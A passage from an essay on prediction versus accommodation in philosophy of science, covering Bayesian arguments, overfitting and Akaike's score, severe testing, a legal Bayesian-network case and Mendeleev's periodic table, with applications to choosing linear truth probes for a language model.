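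Howson and Franklin accepted Maher's calculations but denied that they apply to science. Maher's scientific example was Mendeleev, who used his periodic table to predict new chemical elements. In the coin case, the perfect method is distinct from the list of results. In Mendeleev's case, they argued, the theory of the periodic table takes the place of the method, and it entails the new elements whether or not Mendeleev knew of them when he proposed it. So, they concluded, prediction and accommodation do not differ here. Hudson answers that Mendeleev's successes confirmed his understanding of the elements, much as the caller's successes confirm her knowledge of the coin.

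Howson and Franklin seem right that a chemist who can judge the periodic table's plausibility for herself doesn't need to ask about Mendeleev's method. But nobody can judge the plausibility of a truth probe's several thousand weights by examining them, so researchers using one are closer to the coin caller's audience than to the chemist.

### When the tosses alternate

Marc Lange replied to Maher with a version of the example in which the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads without a break. The caller predicted this sequence, the reciter watched it happen, and both now say that the next toss will continue the pattern. Most people would trust the reciter about as much as the caller. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Lange concluded that the difference in the original example is not really between prediction and accommodation.

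Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the onlooker starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something is making the coin alternate. After ten alternating tosses, the same calculation as before raises this chance to 0.51, and the probability that the eleventh toss continues the pattern is 0.75. After twenty alternating tosses, the probability that the next one continues the pattern is 0.9995. The onlooker gets these figures from the tosses alone. They apply to the reciter as soon as he predicts that the pattern will continue, and after twenty tosses the caller's prediction can hardly be more probable than his.

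Lange explains the difference with an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An *arbitrary conjunction* joins unrelated claims, so establishing one gives no reason to believe the others. An example is the statement that the Sun contains helium, 3 August 2017 was a Thursday and 17 is a prime number. A random-looking list of tosses appears to be an arbitrary conjunction too. If a reciter produces it, the first 99 results give us no reason to believe the hundredth. But if someone called those 99 results in advance, something we have failed to notice probably connects them, and it may extend to the hundredth. With alternating tosses everyone can see a connection, so we don't need the caller's success to infer one.

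This objection to Maher's mathematics is weaker than it seems. In his formula, the caller's lead over the reciter is (1 − δ) times the difference between their chances of having a perfect method, where δ is the chance of getting the next toss right without one. For random-looking tosses, δ is one half, and after ten calls the lead is half of 0.505, or about 0.25. When the tosses clearly alternate, someone without a method will continue the pattern and probably be right, so δ is close to 1 and the lead nearly disappears. The caller may still have shown that she has a method, but it adds little to her chance of being right about the next toss.

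Lange does show that prediction helps only people who cannot see for themselves how the parts of a hypothesis are connected, which is weak predictivism. He also thinks that scientists who build a hypothesis to fit known facts tend to end up with arbitrary conjunctions of claims. His example is the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, whose theory of electricity and magnetism assumed that light travels through a medium called the ether. When optical experiments failed to detect any motion through the ether, Lorentz added the hypothesis that moving objects contract. Evidence for the contraction did not support the rest of the theory, or vice versa, and Lange believes this is essentially why Einstein rejected it as ad hoc.

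A truth probe's labels for a thousand statements look much more like the irregular tosses than the alternating ones. A person reading the probe's weights can't tell whether anything connects the labels beyond their agreement with the known facts. If the probe correctly labels statements it was not fitted to, that is evidence of a connection, though not necessarily one with truth.

### Ten settings and one result

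Howson thought that many apparent advantages of prediction over accommodation have nothing to do with methods or timing. Suppose two theoretical frameworks each start with a probability of one half. The first entails a certain experimental result. The second has a free parameter with ten equally probable settings, and entails the result on only one of them. Experimenters then obtain the result, and defenders of the second framework choose the setting that fits.

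| | Framework that entails the result | Adjustable framework, all ten settings | The one setting that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the result | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The result favours, by 10 to 1, the framework that entails it. The numbers in the table don't depend on when anyone proposed either framework or picked a setting. They would be the same if the defenders of the adjustable framework had blindly guessed the right setting beforehand.

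The last two columns also illustrate what Worrall calls conditional support. The result almost doubles the probability of the fitting version, from 0.05 to 0.09. But the probability of the adjustable framework as a whole falls from 0.5 to 0.09, because the result rules out nine of its ten settings. For someone already certain of that framework, the probability of the fitting setting would rise from 0.1 to 1.

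Howson derives a general version for cases in which the result is as probable under the adjustable framework as it is overall. If the two frameworks start out equally probable, the one that entails the result gains 1/P(E) times as much probability as the adjusted hypothesis does. This factor is ten for a result that had a 1 in 10 chance of occurring, and larger for more surprising results.

But the bonus can be too small to change which framework is more probable. If the adjustable framework had started out thirty times as probable as its rival, it would still be three times as probable afterwards. Howson gives an extreme case in which computers print different sequences of coin tosses. With 1,024 computers, one for each possible sequence of ten tosses, one is certain to predict all ten correctly. But if the prior probability that any of them has a way of predicting coin tosses is zero, it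 stays zero however large the likelihood ratio, so nobody should trust the successful machine on the eleventh toss.

Hudson calls this "cold comfort for predictivists", because the advantage depends on how the prior probabilities happen to be distributed, and a different distribution would favour accommodation just as readily. Howson answers that his result does show "a virtue in prediction per se", but Hudson has the better case. The 10 to 1 advantage would be the same if the theorist behind the successful framework had known the result all along. The adjustable framework gets less support because it spread its probability over ten settings. Still, an onlooker who can't count the settings may learn something from hearing that the theorist had to wait for the result before choosing one.

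The comparison also assumes that we can specify the number of settings and the probability of each. The arithmetic is easy with ten equally probable settings, but there is no agreed list of possible settings for several thousand weights.

### Evidence that everyone already knows

Hudson also objects that one could apply the same result repeatedly, favouring the successful framework a little more each time. The obvious answer is that once people know the result, learning it again changes nothing, but this answer leads to a well-known difficulty called the *problem of old evidence*.

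The philosopher Clark Glymour raised the problem of old evidence in 1980. If people already know E, then P(E) is 1, and so is P(E | H). Bayes' rule then makes P(H | E) equal to P(H), so the evidence gives the hypothesis no support. By 1915, astronomers had known about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds for more than half a century. On this reasoning they could not have counted it in favour of general relativity, but they did, and it was sensible to do so. A strict Bayesian would have to accept a version of the null support thesis that covers every known fact, including those the theorist never used.

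The usual solution, which Howson proposed in 1984, is to calculate the probabilities as if nobody knew the evidence yet. The doctor does this automatically. He knows that the test was positive, but he still asks how often healthy people test positive, and the answer is 5 per cent. Mortera and Thompson add the case of a man who is known to have won a lottery. The 
probability to use is that of his winning if the lottery was fair, which can still be very low. Similarly, astronomers in 1915 could ask how probable Mercury's orbit would be if Newton were right and how probable if Einstein were. Jefferys and Berger estimate that the orbit favours general relativity by about 30 to 1.

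Mortera and Thompson conclude that the problem was only ever a misunderstanding of Bayesian analysis. This is a bit quick, because Glymour was talking about how confident people actually are, and somebody who knows about Mercury's orbit is certain of it. Replacing that certainty with the confidence he would have had if he hadn't known is a repair, and it can be hard to carry out. For example, Newton's theory can be made to yield Mercury's orbit by assuming a dust cloud of the right density, but it is hard to know whether an astronomer who had never heard of the anomaly would have considered dust clouds. The doctor doesn't have this difficulty because he has good statistics on healthy people.

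With the repair, the date on which people learned a fact again makes no difference to how much the fact supports a theory. The repair also answers Hudson's complaint, since setting a fact aside to measure that support doesn't entitle anyone to count it twice.

### What an endorsement reveals

Maher thinks it matters whether the evidence was used in the method that produced the hypothesis. Barnes thinks the basis on which a scientist *endorses* the theory should matter instead, because she may build a theory partly from a known fact and later find such good independent reasons for it that she would accept it without that fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes takes endorsing a theory to mean publicly giving it a probability at least as high as the onlooker's own, and high enough that later successes would be to her credit. A fact is then novel for the theory, relative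 to her, if her endorsement does not rest on having observed it.

Barnes compares two scientists, Peter and Alex, from the point of view of an onlooker, Eva. Peter endorses a theory that entails a fact N, but he doesn't rely on N in endorsing it. Alex endorses the same theory partly because of N. Eva treats the opinions of reputable scientists as evidence, as most people have to outside their own field.

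Suppose that Eva initially gives the theory a probability of 0.2, and that N is five times more probable if the theory is true. When Peter endorses the theory without N, she infers that he has background beliefs that favour it, and raises her probability to 0.5. N then turns out to be true, which multiplies the odds by five and takes her to 0.83. With Alex she learns N at the start, which takes her from 0.2 to 0.56. If she thinks that anybody might endorse the theory after seeing N, his endorsement adds nothing and she stays there. (The figures are only for illustration. Barnes proves the general result under two different ways of keeping the scientists otherwise alike.)

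In this example, Peter's lead comes entirely from his endorsement. Keynes could have accepted that, since Eva learns from the endorsement only that Peter has further reasons. N also confirms Peter's background beliefs, but Eva shouldn't raise her confidence in the theory again because of this, since the 0.83 already reflects N's full effect on the theory's probability. She does now have more reason to trust other conclusions that Peter draws from the same beliefs.

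One attraction of the account is that it makes prediction a matter of degree. A scientist who stakes her reputation on a theory predicts its consequences more strongly than one who mentions it as a possibility. Another attraction is that the account is compatible with the traditional doctrine that how someone discovered a theory has no bearing on whether to believe it. Maher rejects that doctrine because the reliability of a method of discovery is evidence about the theories it produces.

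Unlike the program that fits the probes, the researcher who runs it can endorse one. If she announces before the census that she trusts probe A because its labels seem to follow the birth and housing records rather than the fame of the towns, the census tests her explanation along with the probe. If she only reports whichever probe did best, there is no explanation to test.

### A murder in Long Beach

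The most detailed calculation of how order can matter comes from criminal law. Mortera and Thompson describe a hypothetical case that closely follows a real one in California, in which Thompson advised the defence. Someone has stabbed a drug dealer to death in a park at night. A police officer sees the defendant running away with blood on his clothes, which proves to be the victim's. A local resident saw the defendant and the dealer near the park, and saw nobody else. The defendant refuses to talk to the police. His lawyer says the defendant had gone to buy drugs, saw a third man stab the dealer, and ran.

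A *Bayesian network* represents the case as a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. Each box stands for something uncertain, such as who the killer was or whether the defendant had blood on his clothes. An arrow from the killer box to the blood box means the probability of finding blood depends on who the killer was, and a table attached to the blood box gives that probability for each possible killer. When someone enters a known fact, a computer program uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities in all the other boxes.

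They start with even odds between the two stories and choose the remaining probabilities by their own judgement.

| Evidence | Probability if he is the killer | Probability if he is a witness | Probability of guilt once added |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was running near the scene | 0.99 | 0.8 | 55% |
| The victim's blood was on his clothes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Nobody saw anyone else | 0.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
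| He stayed silent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 97% |

Two more facts then emerge. The defendant says that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy", and a defence expert reports that one bloodstain at the scene came from neither the victim nor the defendant. According to the expert, the stain's DNA profile is about 300 times more probable if a Samoan left it than if someone from the city's other main groups did. Pacific Islanders make up about 1 per cent of the city's population.

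The network puts the probability of the defendant's guilt at 84 per cent if nobody can say whether he knew of the DNA report when he described the killer. With everything else in the case identical, the probability rises to over 90 per cent if he knew of the report and falls to 36 per cent if he didn't.

After the first four items, the odds are about 38 to 1 that he is guilty. The calculation uses a 5 per cent chance that a guilty man who hadn't seen the report would invent a Samoan, because of a local stereotype of Samoan men as big and tough. An innocent witness would name a Samoan only if he saw one, which has a probability of 1 per cent. His statement therefore raises the odds of guilt to about 190 to 1. The DNA then divides them by roughly 300, leaving him more likely innocent than guilty. But a guilty man who had read the report would be certain to blame a Samoan, so the statement no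 longer helps him. The DNA still helps him, but not enough, because a Samoan killer was so improbable to begin with.

The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because the 36 per cent depends heavily on the chance that a guilty man would invent a Samoan. The authors considered setting that chance at 1 per cent instead of 5, which by the same rough arithmetic would lower the probability of guilt to about 11 per cent.

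For most of the evidence, the order made no difference. A killer is slightly more likely than a witness to run from the scene, and this holds whether the defence thought of its story before or after learning that the defendant ran. Mortera and Thompson therefore reject any general rule about old and new evidence. They point out that the defendant's statement is the old evidence if he speaks before the DNA report and the new evidence if he speaks after it. The important factor is whether he could have shaped his story to fit the report.

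The comparison with science is limited. The defendant's story is valuable because he may have seen the killer, but scientists do not usually get their theories by directly observing what the theories describe. They need some other connection between the facts and the theory, such as Maher's reliable method. A truth probe might have one. The records of births and housing affected the model's activations, which determine probe A's label. Probe B's label is connected in the same way to what people say about Halmouth.

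New evidence can also be weaker than old if people shape it to fit a theory, which was Dellsén's worry about predictions. In an earlier network analysis, Thompson considered a legal case that rested on an eyewitness and a forensic scientist. If the scientist knows that the eyewitness has already identified the defendant, he may be more inclined to find a match, and the two pieces of evidence together are then weaker than if he had not known. The same could happen to a researcher who favours probe A and has to decide whether a vaguely worded statement has come true.

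## Overfitting and chance findings as reasons to distrust a fit

Nobody can measure how badly someone has fudged a theory, but statisticians can measure something similar for the narrower problem of fitting curves to data.

Suppose a student hangs weights on a spring and measures how far it stretches. The spring stretches one centimetre per weight, but she misreads the ruler slightly each time.

| Weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
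|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured stretch (cm) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.1 |

The best straight line misses these points by up to four millimetres. A fifth-degree polynomial, a formula containing powers up to the fifth, has six adjustable numbers and can pass exactly through all six. But for a seventh weight, the line predicts a stretch of 7.0 centimetres and the curve predicts −6.4, which would make the spring more than six centimetres shorter than it was with nothing on it.

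The curve overfits because it reproduces her misreadings as if they were the behaviour of the spring. The resulting errors are usually smaller between the measurements than beyond them. The same mistake is possible without algebra. In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, the philosopher John Norton imagines a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The hypothesis that the bus cycles through exactly these three times fits perfectly, but most passengers would sensibly conclude that it comes at about twelve.

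### Akaike's score

Advice to prefer simple curves doesn't tell anyone how much misfit to put up with for the sake of simplicity. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out an answer. He considered whole families of curves, such as all straight lines or all fifth-degree polynomials, and gave each family a score:

score = log P(data | best-fitting member) − k

The first term is the *log-likelihood*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the family's best-fitting curve gives to the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The family with the highest score is expected to predict new data best.

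Suppose the best straight line through a larger set of measurements has a log-likelihood of −52 and three adjustable parameters: its height, its slope and the typical size of the measurement errors. The best fifth-degree curve has a log-likelihood of −49 and seven parameters.

| Family | Log-likelihood | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | −52 | 3 | −55 |
| Fifth-degree curves | −49 | 7 | −56 |

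The curve makes the data about 20 times as probable as the line does, since e³ is about 20. The line still has the better score, so it should predict better.

Tuning a parameter to noisy data raises the log-likelihood of that data, on average, about half a unit above what the true curve would give. On a new data set of the same size with different noise, the same tuning loses about half a unit. The penalty is therefore one unit per parameter. *The Overfitting Principles Supporting AIC* studies this match between the spurious gain on old data and the loss of accuracy on an independent repetition.

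If the straight line is true, adding four unnecessary parameters should improve the fit by about two units just by fitting noise. In the example the improvement was three units, and by the usual large-sample approximation, noise would produce an improvement at least that large about one time in five. So the evidence for the extra bends is weak, but a one-point difference in score is not much evidence against them either. With twice as much data, a real advantage of three units would grow to about six while the penalty stayed at four, so the curve would score better.

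Akaike derived the penalty from assumptions about the data, chiefly that the data are plentiful and that the truth lies in the family under test. Norton emphasises that the penalty does not rest on a principle that nature is simple. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, argue that a rival measure of simplicity does better on small samples.

A more awkward problem is that people can cheat when they count parameters. Someone could take the best fifth-degree curve, write all but one of its fitted numbers into the formula as constants, and claim that the new family has a single adjustable parameter. Its score would be −49 − 1 = −50, which easily beats the line. Douglas and Magnus point out that no formal rule forbids this, because scientists sometimes have good reasons to fix a parameter in advance. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott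 Sober call this the *subfamily problem*, and *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* argues that their solution is not fully satisfactory.

A natural way to decide whether the constants count as parameters is to ask where they came from. They should count if they came from these data, but not if they came from an earlier theory. Applying this rule requires knowing how the theory was built, which Akaike's score was supposed to make unnecessary.

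### Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use this framework to work out when prediction matters. They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator waits until she has all the data and then builds her theory to fit them. An onlooker wants to know whose theory will be more accurate in future.

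If Penny, the predictor, and the accommodator have the same theory, it will do equally well whoever proposed it. If they have different theories and the onlooker can see both, he can calculate each theory's score and choose the theory with the higher one. Hitchcock and Sober think Penny's successful prediction then adds nothing, because the score already takes account of all the data she predicted.

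Penny gains an advantage when the onlooker can't see the theories. Suppose he knows only that Annie's curve passes exactly through all her points, and that Penny's passes exactly through her early points and close to the later ones. Both have probably overfitted. But Penny can't have fitted the noise in data she didn't have, so her theory is the safer choice.

He should also prefer Penny if he has no idea how either of them chose a curve. Suppose he thinks each is equally likely to have overfitted or to have balanced fit against simplicity. Suppose too that a balanced curve would predict the later data accurately 80 per cent of the time and an overfitted one 20 per cent. Penny's success then raises the probability that she balanced fit against simplicity from 50 to 80 per cent. Annie's close fit doesn't raise the probability that she did, since an overfitted curve fits the data at least as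 closely as a balanced one.

However, if the onlooker knows that both used Akaike's score, he should prefer Annie, because she had more data and her method protected her against overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober therefore fault accommodation only when it lacks such protection. If they are right, researchers who have a good safeguard should eventually fit all the known data, including the data they first used for testing.

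The argument for trusting Penny depends on a comparison of likelihoods:

P(accurate prediction | she balanced) > P(accurate prediction | she overfitted)

This gives the onlooker information about her method. He can infer her theory's future accuracy from it only if balanced theories are generally more accurate than overfitted ones. The philosopher Wang-Yen Lee says that Hitchcock and Sober's argument rests on two likelihood inequalities, and he argues that there is no good reason to believe the second. He also thinks their argument has a surprising implication in favor of accommodation.

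The argument could fail whether or not Lee is right about their exact formulation. The 80 and 20 per cent in the example are invented, and in some cases the real figures would be nearly equal. Four unnecessary parameters lower the log-likelihood of a new data set of the same size by about two units. With 20 measurements, that is a tenth of a unit each, which somebody might notice, but with 2,000 it is only a thousandth. If Penny had that much data to begin with, she would have predicted the rest almost equally well whether or not she had overfitted, so her success would be little evidence either way.

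This limit on the argument is fairly harmless, because it applies where overfitting does little damage. When overfitting would do a lot of damage, a successful prediction is good evidence that it hasn't happened.

Douglas and Magnus think prediction remains useful even for people who can calculate scores. The score depends on assumptions that calculating it doesn't test, and on a sensible way of grouping theories into families. Successful predictions are some evidence that the assumptions are right and the grouping is sensible. They also note that the philosopher Paul Churchland made the same point about overfitting without using Akaike's formula. His example is a neural network, a program with many adjustable connections, that learns to tell rocks from mines by their sonar echoes. If it has too much internal structure, it can store the right answer for each training echo and learn nothing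 that helps with a new one.

Hitchcock and Sober's argument supports only a weak, local predictivism, in which people have a reason to prefer predictions if they can't inspect a theory or don't trust their way of scoring it. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often scientists are in that situation. Researchers choosing between two linear truth probes usually are in it, because both probes have the same number of weights, so Akaike's penalty can't separate them.

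### Severe tests

In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) defends the view that a hypothesis passes a *severe test* when the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

Suppose that, in Mayo's example of the class average, a teacher calculates an average of 61. Other scores would have led her to a different average, which would have fitted them just as well. But if the average were really 58, she would not have got 61 unless she had made an arithmetic mistake. So the hypothesis that the average is 61 has passed an extremely severe test.

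This shows what was wrong with Giere's argument for the null support thesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Mayo distinguishes two things he could mean by saying a fit was certain no matter what. The fit was certain whatever the scores were, but it would be worthless as evidence only if it had been certain whether or not the hypothesis was true, which it was not.

Howson's urn is a similar, though less perfect, example. The procedure behind the estimate of 30 per cent always produces a hypothesis that fits the draws, but if the draws are fair, that hypothesis misses the true proportion only about 4 per cent of the time.

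Mayo also applies the idea to the eclipse observations of 1919, which tested Einstein's prediction that the Sun would bend starlight. Two sets of results supported him and a third seemed to refute him. The astronomers rejected the third, saying that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo argues that the evidence for damage was good enough for this explanation to pass a severe test, even though it looks like an excuse made to save the theory. Hudson doubts that the evidence was that good. Both seem to agree that what matters is whether the astronomers could have found such evidence if the mirror had been fine.

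### One correlation out of forty

Mayo doesn't approve of every hypothesis built from data. In 1959 the statistician Leslie Kish described a study that compared how parents had fed, weaned and toilet-trained their infants with the children's later traits, including nail-biting and adjustment to school. The researchers found several strong correlations, but they had looked at a great many pairs of practices and traits.

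Suppose a study tests 40 correlations and in fact none of them exists. For each one, the researchers use the common 5 per cent level, which means they will announce a correlation only if a result so strong would occur less than 5 per cent of the time by chance. If the tests are independent, then

P(no false finding) = 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

P(at least one false finding) ≈ 1 − 0.13 = 0.87

So the researchers will find at least one correlation about 87 per cent of the time, and two on average. If they then publish a paper only about nail-biting and early weaning, readers will think the hypothesis had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, although the researchers had an 87 per cent chance of finding something to publish. Mayo calls the 5 per cent the nominal error probability and the 87 per cent the actual one.

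One remedy is to demand stronger evidence for each correlation. If the researchers test all 40 at the 0.125 per cent level (5 per cent divided by 40), their chance of any false finding falls back to just under 5 per cent. But readers can check this only if they know the researchers ran 40 tests. This is one argument for preregistration, where researchers publish their plans before they see the results.

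Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo seems to be using two definitions. For the class average, she asks whether this particular hypothesis would have fitted if it were false, but for the correlations she asks whether the researchers would have found some hypothesis or other that fitted. The class average would fail the second test, since the teacher was bound to find an average that fitted, and the 39 other correlations would be irrelevant if she applied the first test to nail-biting.

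Mayo answers that this is a false dilemma, because a severity calculation has to include the rule by which someone arrived at the hypothesis. This seems right to me only if we judge the rule by how often it leads to false conclusions. The two cases then differ. The teacher's rule always produces a conclusion, and that conclusion is practically always true. The correlation hunter's rule nearly always produces one too, but when there are no real correlations, it is always false.

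Searching through many hypotheses is a different problem from overfitting a single complicated one, and Akaike's score does not correct for it. Adding a correlation to a model adds one parameter, so it improves the score whenever it raises the log-likelihood by more than one unit. If the correlation isn't real, this still happens by chance about 16 per cent of the time. Among 40 such correlations, at least one will almost certainly improve the score. The penalty depends only on the number of parameters in the final model, so it is the same however many other models the researchers tried and discarded.

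With enough freedom to search, people can always find a hypothesis that fits better than the truth. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog, gives an extreme example from the statistician George Barnard, the hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". When a fair coin is tossed 20 times, the sequence it produces has a probability of less than one in a million under the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but a probability of 1 under the hypothesis that it had to land in exactly that sequence.

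A researcher looking for truth probes can overfit even if each probe is simple. She might fit probes at every layer of a model, on several sets of statements and with several fitting programs, and then report the one that did best. Its score on the statements she used to choose it will be too high an estimate of its accuracy on new statements.

### Why holding data back works as well as waiting

The student with the spring could have found her mistake without hanging another weight. If she had put the sixth measurement aside, she could have drawn a fourth-degree curve exactly through the other five. That curve gives 13.3 centimetres for six weights, but she measured 6.1. A straight line through the same five points gives 5.9.

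The test works because her misreading of the sixth measurement had no influence on the curve. A curve can fit the noise only in data used to construct it. For overfitting, it therefore makes no difference whether she took a measurement last week and set it aside or will take it tomorrow. Dellsén (2025) argues more generally, in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, that existing data can provide any benefit of prediction if they played no role in constructing the hypothesis.

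Held-out data also fix the problem of the 40 correlations. The researchers can look for the strongest correlation in the data from half of the children, then test only that one on the other half. If that correlation is due to chance, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, no matter how many correlations they searched.

Putting a measurement aside usually makes the fitted curve a bit worse, because it is fitted to five points instead of six. *Cross-validation* reduces this problem by leaving out each measurement once. Each time, the student fits a line and a curve to the other five and records how far each misses the one she left out. She then compares their average errors, chooses a line or a curve, and can fit that type to all six measurements, much as Annie would.

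Held-out data are no longer held out once a researcher uses them to choose a probe. If she tries 40 probes on the same reserved statements and keeps the best, she is searching for correlations again, and she needs another set of statements to measure how well that probe works. Facts that nobody knows yet have a practical advantage because she can't look at them while choosing.

A more serious limitation is that held-out data usually come from the same source as the rest. If the end of the student's ruler has worn away by three millimetres, all her measurements are wrong by the same amount, including any she puts aside and any she takes tomorrow with the same ruler.

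Probe B, which follows what most people would say, labelled every held-out statement correctly, and it needn't have overfitted to do so. Popular opinion matches the truth in that collection, so the pattern the probe found will hold for other statements from it. An argument about overfitting therefore gives the researchers no reason to prefer probe A. They need statements on which popular opinion is wrong, and those could be old or new.

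### Models that fit the noise and still predict well

Models with thousands of parameters often predict well even when they fit noisy data exactly, despite what the discussion so far suggests. Very large neural networks, for example, can fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and still do well on new examples. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*.

A simple linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 noisy measurements. One input varies a great deal and carries the real pattern, and 10,000 other inputs are small random numbers unrelated to the pattern. Many sets of weights fit the measurements exactly, and the fitting program picks the set with the smallest weights overall. It fits the pattern with the large input, which needs only a small weight, and fits the noise by spreading tiny weights over the 10,000 irrelevant inputs.

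For a new case, the irrelevant inputs take new random values and their contributions mostly cancel. The error they add is typically about √(100/10,000), or one tenth, of the size of the original noise. So although the model fits the noise perfectly, its predictions are only slightly worse. With only 100 or so irrelevant inputs, the weights would have to be much larger and the predictions could be very poor, so in this example adding more useless parameters improves the model.

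The student's polynomial had no spare room of this kind. It could reach her misreadings only by bending the whole curve.

*What is overfitting?*, the abstract of a philosophical talk, argues that benign overfitting, where a huge model fits noise exactly and still predicts well, is puzzling only because "overfitting" has two meanings. In the first sense, a model overfits when its error on the training data is very different from its error on new data, or from the lowest achievable error. In the second, it overfits when a simpler model would generalise better. Benign overfitting is surprising only to someone who expects simpler models to generalise better.

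The distinction is useful, but Hitchcock and Sober's account still needs some revision. Their general claim, that accommodation is risky when nothing guards against overfitting, doesn't depend on counting parameters, but their use of Akaike's score does. The derivation of that score assumes many more data than parameters, so it doesn't justify using the score for a model with 10,001 weights and 100 measurements. Their onlooker also can't treat an exact fit as a warning sign, because he would expect a model like this to fit exactly whether it predicts well or badly. Churchland's claim about networks with too much internal structure needs the same correction.

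If anything, prediction becomes more valuable with very large models. When the number of parameters was a fair guide to overfitting, an onlooker could sometimes judge a theory by counting them. That number is no longer a fair guide for very large models, so he mostly has to test them on data they were not fitted to.

Linear truth probes often have more weights than training examples. A probe may have several thousand weights and only a few hundred labelled statements, so it can usually fit every label exactly, even if some of the labels are wrong. Researchers can't tell from the fit whether the extra weights are harmless, because that depends on how the activations vary and how the fitting program chooses among the exact fits.

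## What the history of science shows

Both sides of the debate appeal to history. Historical cases can show whether scientists have regularly given predictions extra weight, but not whether predictions deserve it. The cases are still worth knowing, because people who were good at finding successful theories probably had some sense of what counts in a theory's favour.

Barnes points out that in any real case a theory either predicted a fact or accommodated it, so historians can't compare how much support the same fact gave in each role. They have to compare different facts or imagine a different history.

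### Mendeleev's gaps

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements in order of atomic weight, which is roughly an atom's weight relative to a hydrogen atom. Similar properties recurred at intervals, so he could line up similar elements in groups. In a few places this worked only if he left a gap, and he concluded that the gaps belonged to undiscovered elements. Chemists later discovered three of them: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886.

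Mendeleev usually estimated an element's property by averaging the values for its four neighbours in the table. Scerri and Worrall repeat his example of selenium, whose neighbours have atomic weights of 32, 75, 80 and 127.5. The average is 78.6, close to the accepted value of 79, but the first real test of the method was gallium.

| Property of gallium | Mendeleev's prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
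| Atomic weight | about 69 | 69.35 |
| Density (g/cm³) | about 6.0 | 4.7, later corrected to 5.935 |
| Atomic volume (weight divided by density) | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| Melting point | between indium's 155 °C and aluminium's 660 °C | 30 °C |

Mendeleev predicted an atomic weight of 45 for scandium, and chemists found 44.6. He predicted 72 for germanium, which was right. He clearly failed to predict the melting point of gallium. He explained it afterwards by a trend he had never mentioned before, and Scerri and Worrall find no sign that anyone counted this explanation in his favour.

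Maher used the reception of Mendeleev's periodic table to support predictivism. He said that chemists were sceptical of the table until gallium and scandium were discovered, and then confidently expected the third element Mendeleev had predicted. The 1871 table already covered 62 elements, so Maher argued that two more could hardly have made such a difference unless chemists gave them extra weight as predictions. Lipton agreed, writing that "sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions".

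Their only evidence for this change of heart was the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society awarded Mendeleev in 1882. But he shared it with the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had an almost identical table and had predicted no new elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among known elements and doesn't mention gallium or scandium. Michael Akeroyd, in a 2003 response to Scerri and Worrall, objected that they make too much of this omission. Scerri, replying to Barnes, still found it a little puzzling if the judges had been impressed mainly by the predictions. One citation is weak evidence either way, but it doesn't support Maher's account.

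### What chemists wrote

The historian Stephen Brush looked for better evidence in the chemistry journals and textbooks of the time. He examined 244 textbooks published between 1871 and 1890 in America, Britain, Germany and France. Of these, 76 mention Mendeleev's periodic law, and 43 of the 76 mention the successful predictions. The predictions also appear in 65 of the 197 journal articles that mention the law.

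Brush concluded that, other things being equal, chemists gave more credit for predicting a new element than for fitting a known one into the table. He added that they did not give 31 times as much, which is the ratio of the 62 known elements to the two new ones. But in his ranking of their reasons for accepting the periodic law, the fit between the atomic weights and properties of known elements came first, corrections to accepted atomic weights came second, and new elements came third.

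Scerri and Worrall think these conclusions don't fit together. Brush says the law attracted little attention until the discovery of gallium, but if chemists accepted it mainly because it fit the known elements, they should have taken an interest from the start. Scerri and Worrall also argue that an author won over by the predictions would surely have mentioned them, and many authors didn't.

The second argument is weaker than it looks. A textbook author has to explain how the known elements fit together, whatever convinced him of the law, but he can easily leave out the story of gallium. The predictions also concerned only three elements out of more than sixty, so if over half of the authors who covered the law singled them out, those elements got far more than their share of attention. Authors may still have included the predictions because they made a good story rather than because they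 found them convincing.

Citation counts are even harder to interpret. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* reports that the table received three times as many citations between 1876 and 1885 as in its first four years. If these are totals, citations per year rose by only a fifth.

### Did the date matter?

Scerri and Worrall's best argument starts from the fact that Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium without knowing about Mendeleev's prediction. His discovery didn't depend on Mendeleev's work, so it could just as well have come in 1868, a year before the first table. Mendeleev would then have placed gallium in the same position, but as a known element. Scerri and Worrall call it "frankly bizarre" to think that gallium would have supported the table much less in that case.

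This is convincing against anyone who thinks the date matters in itself, but a weak predictivist has an answer. Mendeleev drew up about 65 versions of his table, and he didn't always follow his own rules. Averaging gallium's neighbours gives an atomic weight of 70.9, but he published about 69 and never explained why. If chemists had known about gallium in 1868, they would have had to wonder whether he had adjusted the table or the number to fit it. They could rule this out because gallium was discovered after he published his prediction.

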